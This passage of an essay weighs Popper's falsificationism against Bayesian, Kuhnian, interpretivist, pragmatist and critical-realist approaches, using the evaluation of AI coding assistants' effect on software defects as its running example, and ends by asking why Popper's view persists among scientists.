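Let H₁ be that the assistant cuts defects by a third, so that each defect has a 0.4 chance of coming from the assistant's half, and H₀ that it makes no difference, so that the chance is 0.5. For the company's result, 160 defects out of 400, the ratio is:

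(0.4¹⁶⁰ × 0.6²⁴⁰) / 0.5⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3,100

Someone who initially gave H₁ only a 10% chance and H₀ the other 90% should now give H₁ a 99.7% chance. A manager can weigh that probability against the price of the assistant, whereas Popper never meant his degree of corroboration to measure how likely the claim is to be true.

Suppose the result had been the other way round, with 240 of the 400 defects in the assistant's half. The same calculation would make a Bayesian who had considered only these two hypotheses practically certain that the assistant makes no difference. But an assistant that makes no difference would produce such a lopsided result less than once in 10,000 experiments. The assistant almost certainly increases defects, a hypothesis she had not considered.

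Gelman and Shalizi think this is a general fault of Bayesian confirmation, because updating only redistributes belief among the models someone has already thought of. In social science, they say, all of those models are false. Adding "none of the above" as a hypothesis doesn't help much, since nobody can say how probable the data would be if it were true.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend using Bayesian methods to fit a model and then trying to refute it. The statistician simulates new data from the fitted model, compares them with the real data, and changes the model where the two differ. The starting probabilities are part of the model, so this tests them too. In a study of American elections, Gelman and other colleagues first assumed that income affected voting equally in every state. Graphs showed that this assumption did not fit the data. When they let the effect vary by state, they found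 a much larger difference between how rich and poor people voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. A model of the effect of coding assistants could be wrong in the same way if it assumed the effect was equal in all projects.

*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this approach "falsificationist Bayesianism". Mayo, usually a critic of Bayesian statistics, welcomes it in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) as a Bayesian version of her own approach. But Gelman and Shalizi are not orthodox Popperians. They consider Popper's account of testing inadequate for statistical hypotheses and find little use for his ideas on probability. They also already assume that their models are false, so they test them to find out where the models fail.

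A defender of Bayesian confirmation can answer that people making decisions still need probabilities. Gelman and Shalizi partly agree and accept that the probabilities of models can be useful for prediction if nobody takes them too seriously.

### Kuhn's normal science

The American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science. They share a paradigm, a solved problem that serves as a model for solving others, and they don't question the assumptions that come with it. When a result conflicts with the paradigm, they usually put it aside as a puzzle for later. If enough of these anomalies build up, the field enters a crisis, and scientists may switch to a new paradigm.

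Sharing assumptions saves time. If researchers all measure assistants on the same benchmark, they can compare results without first arguing about what a defect is. But if the benchmark is bad, a whole field can make the same mistake, as happened when software researchers copied one another's method of finding bug fixes by keyword. A Kuhnian would answer that nobody can question everything at once, and that a bad measure will eventually cause enough trouble for people to replace it.

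Gelman and Shalizi report that detailed historical studies make Kuhn's sharp line between normal science and revolutions hard to sustain. They suggest that small revolutions happen all the time, sometimes several in a couple of hours of statistical consulting, and they consider their own views much closer to Popper's. Researchers studying AI-generated code don't yet agree on how to measure its quality, so a newcomer has little normal science to join.

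### Studying meanings, usefulness and mechanisms

Interpretivists study what people's experiences mean to them. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 57 industry developers about their experience with these tools. An interpretivist might follow such a survey with long interviews to learn what a developer means when she says she "checked" the assistant's code.

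Ralph and colleagues find interpretivism sensible but "deeply unsatisfying", because it can't be used to compare competing technologies. On this view, two accounts of the same events may conflict and still be equally valid if each is coherent. If one developer says the assistant halved her bugs and another says it doubled his, the interpretivist learns something about both people but not how many bugs there were.

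An interpretivist could reply, as Ralph and colleagues themselves point out, that users and developers often disagree about what is a bug. A user may be baffled by an error message that its author thinks is clear. Someone who counts defects without asking either may count the wrong thing. In 2016, *Towards a Theory of Affect and Software Developers' Performance* described interpretivism as established in information systems but still emerging in software engineering. *Designing a Syllabus for a Course on Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) lists it among the field's common philosophical stances, along with post-positivism, critical theory and pragmatism.

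Pragmatists judge ideas by what they achieve in practice. *Action Research Can Swing the Balance in Experimental Software Engineering* (2013) calls pragmatism the engineering approach to research, because pragmatists prefer practical knowledge to abstract knowledge and will use any suitable method to get it. Ralph and colleagues object that pragmatism requires a reliable measure of usefulness but doesn't explain how to find one. For example, a team may keep using an assistant they enjoy while the team's code slowly gets worse.

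Pragmatists can borrow better tests from elsewhere, including Popper. In action research, researchers plan a change in a real organisation, carry it out, reflect on the results and start again. They usually can't control other influences or repeat a study under the same conditions. *Action-Research and Critical Rationalism* (da Cunha and de Figueiredo, 2002) argues that such work can still be rigorous if researchers try to refute their current interpretation in every cycle and look for data that contradict it. For example, if the assistant seems to help in the first month, the researchers should next visit the team that likes it least. This is good advice, but they may still be unable to tell whether the assistant or a new manager caused an improvement.

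Critical realism comes from the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar. Kotta (2011), in *Engineering education, practice and engineering education research*, explains that Bhaskar distinguished mechanisms from the events they produce, and those events from the ones people experience. A mechanism may exist without acting, or act without anyone noticing. A critical realist who finds that defects fell when a team adopted an assistant therefore also wants to know how the assistant brought that about.

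*Comment Traps* (2025) investigates one possible mechanism. Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment, which assistants still read. The researchers compared prompts with no commented-out code, harmless commented-out code, and defective commented-out code. The assistants wrote more defects when the prompt included defective code, and the comparison with harmless code showed that the extra text alone did not cause the increase. If this mechanism matters in practice, assistants should do worse in projects with a lot of faulty commented-out code, and an average over all projects would hide that difference.

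Kotta applies critical realism to engineering disasters. The official list of technical failures behind the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England included a modification that nobody had fully assessed or pressure-tested. Kotta objects that these were human failures, and that investigators should also ask what in the organisation led people to act as they did. She cites the even worse disaster at Bhopal, in India, ten years later as a sign that engineers learned little from Flixborough, but one disaster at another company's plant on another continent is weak evidence for that.

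An investigator can easily invent a mechanism that nobody can observe, and could blame any accident on "a culture of carelessness". Critical realists can check such a mechanism by testing what else it should cause, as *Comment Traps* did, but a critical rationalist would do the same. Bhaskar argued that nature must be fairly uniform because otherwise science would not have been so successful. Ralph and colleagues accept this, but the argument relies on past successes to show how nature behaves in general, so it doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction.

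A design scientist could use the same finding to build an assistant that removes old code from comments before the AI model reads them. If the model then makes fewer mistakes, she has a useful tool, though she knows only that it worked with one model on one set of tasks. She can also state an engineering theory ("removing such comments cuts defects by at least a tenth with any current model") and test it on other models. Other people could then use the idea after her tool is obsolete.

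### Other charges against Popper

Ralph and colleagues favour realism and call falsificationism an "epistemological cul-de-sac", partly because refuting a claim requires assuming that nature will not change. An assistant that fails to reduce defects in March might reduce them in June. This is a good objection to using the March result as a forecast. But that result still refutes the claim that the assistant always reduces defects, even if it does reduce them in June.

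Ralph and colleagues also argue that falsificationists thought they could test theories in isolation, treated observation as unproblematic, and had no place for causes that only make an effect more likely. These charges fit popular falsificationism better than Popper's own view. He acknowledged the Duhem–Quine problem, held that every observation is an interpretation, and proposed a rule for rejecting probability claims. But Ralph and colleagues are right that researchers need ways to check whether a measure captures what they care about, and Popper offers little help with this.

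Ulrich thinks Popper recognised too few sources of criticism. In Popper's account of science, a criticism succeeds when it shows that a claim contradicts an accepted observation report. Ulrich would add ethics, the analysis of language, and open discussion with everyone a project affects. He also wants researchers to practise "boundary critique", which means examining what their study leaves out. For example, an experiment might find that a coding assistant reduces defects because it counts only those found in the first three months, while other people have to maintain the code for ten years. The experiment's observation reports don't contradict its conclusion, but the maintainers have a good reason to object.

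Critical rationalists can reply that Popper wanted all views to be open to criticism, including those that no observation could refute. Gelman and Shalizi add that he thought scientific objectivity came from the institutions and traditions of a community rather than the impartiality of individual scientists. Ulrich's charge is therefore too strong against critical rationalism as a whole, but fair against researchers who think falsifiability is enough. Popper also says much less than Ulrich about how to bring outsiders into the discussion.

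Oddly Influenced's *The incomplete API (36 Views of Mount CritRat)*, a May 2026 essay, argues that nobody could do science by following critical rationalism alone. The blogger, who worked in software development, compares it to an incomplete API, the set of functions that one piece of software offers to others. In about 1985 the blogger was writing instructions for a new API and found that one function needed a special key that no other function supplied, so the example task in the instructions was impossible. The essay argues that critical rationalists likewise take for granted that someone else will design the experiments, evaluate the results and get people to work together.

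The essay is right that Popper's method is incomplete, but an incomplete method can still be worth following. Knight and Leveson needed statistics and a trusted reference program to test redundant software, and Popper supplied neither. They could get both elsewhere, and Popper's demand for a claim that can fail was still useful to them.

*A swerve in the series* (2026), from the same blog, makes the stronger charge that critical rationalism helps people with certain habits of thought indulge their biases. Its main evidence is that leading critical rationalists misjudged Marxism and made intemperate remarks about quantum mechanics. Even if they did, other philosophers have also been confidently wrong, and the blog doesn't show that critical rationalists are wrong more often.

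### Why the view persists

Most philosophers of science reject at least part of Popper's view, but *Demolishing prejudices to get to the foundations* (Del Santo and Cardelli, 2018) quotes the historian Helge Kragh's judgement that it has had more impact on practising scientists than any other philosophy of science. Some explanations for this influence have much more evidence than others.

The best-supported explanation for critical rationalism's persistence is that people can accept falsification without agreeing on metaphysics, such as whether the things a theory describes really exist. Del Santo and Cardelli quote physicists with very different philosophical outlooks who describe their method in much the same way. Herbert Pietschmann knew the philosophy of science well, Richard Feynman knew almost none, and David Deutsch has followed Popper since he was a student. All three said that scientists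 guess and then let tests eliminate the wrong guesses. But Del Santo and Cardelli chose the quotations to support their point, and people's descriptions of their own work are poor evidence of what they do. The quotations also don't show that the lack of metaphysics attracted these physicists.

There is some indirect evidence that critical rationalism spreads because it is simple to teach. Mendez and colleagues cite Popper's rule about falsifiability in the introduction to a book for teachers of software engineering research. They also observe that students can go through a whole experiment or survey in a course, while studies whose design changes along the way are much harder to fit in. Ralph and colleagues complain that most computer scientists learn little philosophy of science, and that what they do learn tends to be positivism and falsificationism. Teaching does seem to pass the view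 on, but none of this shows that teachers choose it because it is simple. The view may also be simple to apply in peer review, because a referee can ask of any paper what result would have refuted its claim, but this is a conjecture.

Another conjecture is that critical rationalism appeals to programmers because it resembles testing and debugging. A programmer guesses where a fault is, tries something that would show the guess to be wrong, and guesses again. But programmers also spend much of their time building things. Del Santo and Cardelli cite the chemist Roald Hoffmann, who found falsification "rather irrelevant" to making new molecules, because chemists who do this are not seriously trying to refute a theory. If a view has to match people's daily work to catch on, critical rationalism should be more popular with testers than with designers, which a survey could check.

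Another, weaker conjecture is that critical rationalism persists because tests in computing take little time or money. A computer can run millions of tests overnight, so a programmer loses little when a guess is refuted. But falsification is also popular with particle physicists, whose experiments are among the most expensive in the world, and in information systems, where researchers often have to recruit people or organisations to study. Quick, inexpensive tests may make the method easier to practise without explaining why people believe in it.

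A less flattering conjecture is that the view persists because researchers can profess it without following it. A researcher can cite Popper in her introduction and reject a null hypothesis without ever exposing her own theory to refutation. Philosophers' objections to the method then hardly affect her, since she wasn't using it.

### Is mainstream method Popper's at all?

Some people deny that critical rationalism has succeeded at all. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society*, admire Popper but call his ideas "remarkably unsuccessful" and say that mainstream ideas about scientific method are completely different from his. They offer little evidence for this beyond their impression that scientists have become the narrow specialists Popper warned against.

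Better evidence comes from information systems. In *Why is the hypothetico-deductive (H-D) method in information systems…*, Siponen and Klaavuniemi find many fundamental differences between what the field presents as Popper's method and what Popper wrote. Mao and colleagues give the example of some researchers who think Popper required strict rules for developing a hypothesis, when he thought people could simply guess one. The surveys of computing papers also support this, since few of the papers they covered tested a stated hypothesis.

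The dissenters are therefore largely right about practice, at least in computing, while Kragh may still be right about what scientists say they believe. If so, the ideal that has persisted is mostly a simplified version of Popper's. People who agree on this disagree about what to do. Mao and colleagues want their field to stop claiming to follow Popper and admit that it relies on induction. Salovaara and Merikivi (2015), in *IS Research Would Benefit from Falsification*, also think the field relies heavily on induction, but they want researchers to spend more time trying to refute and correct existing models.
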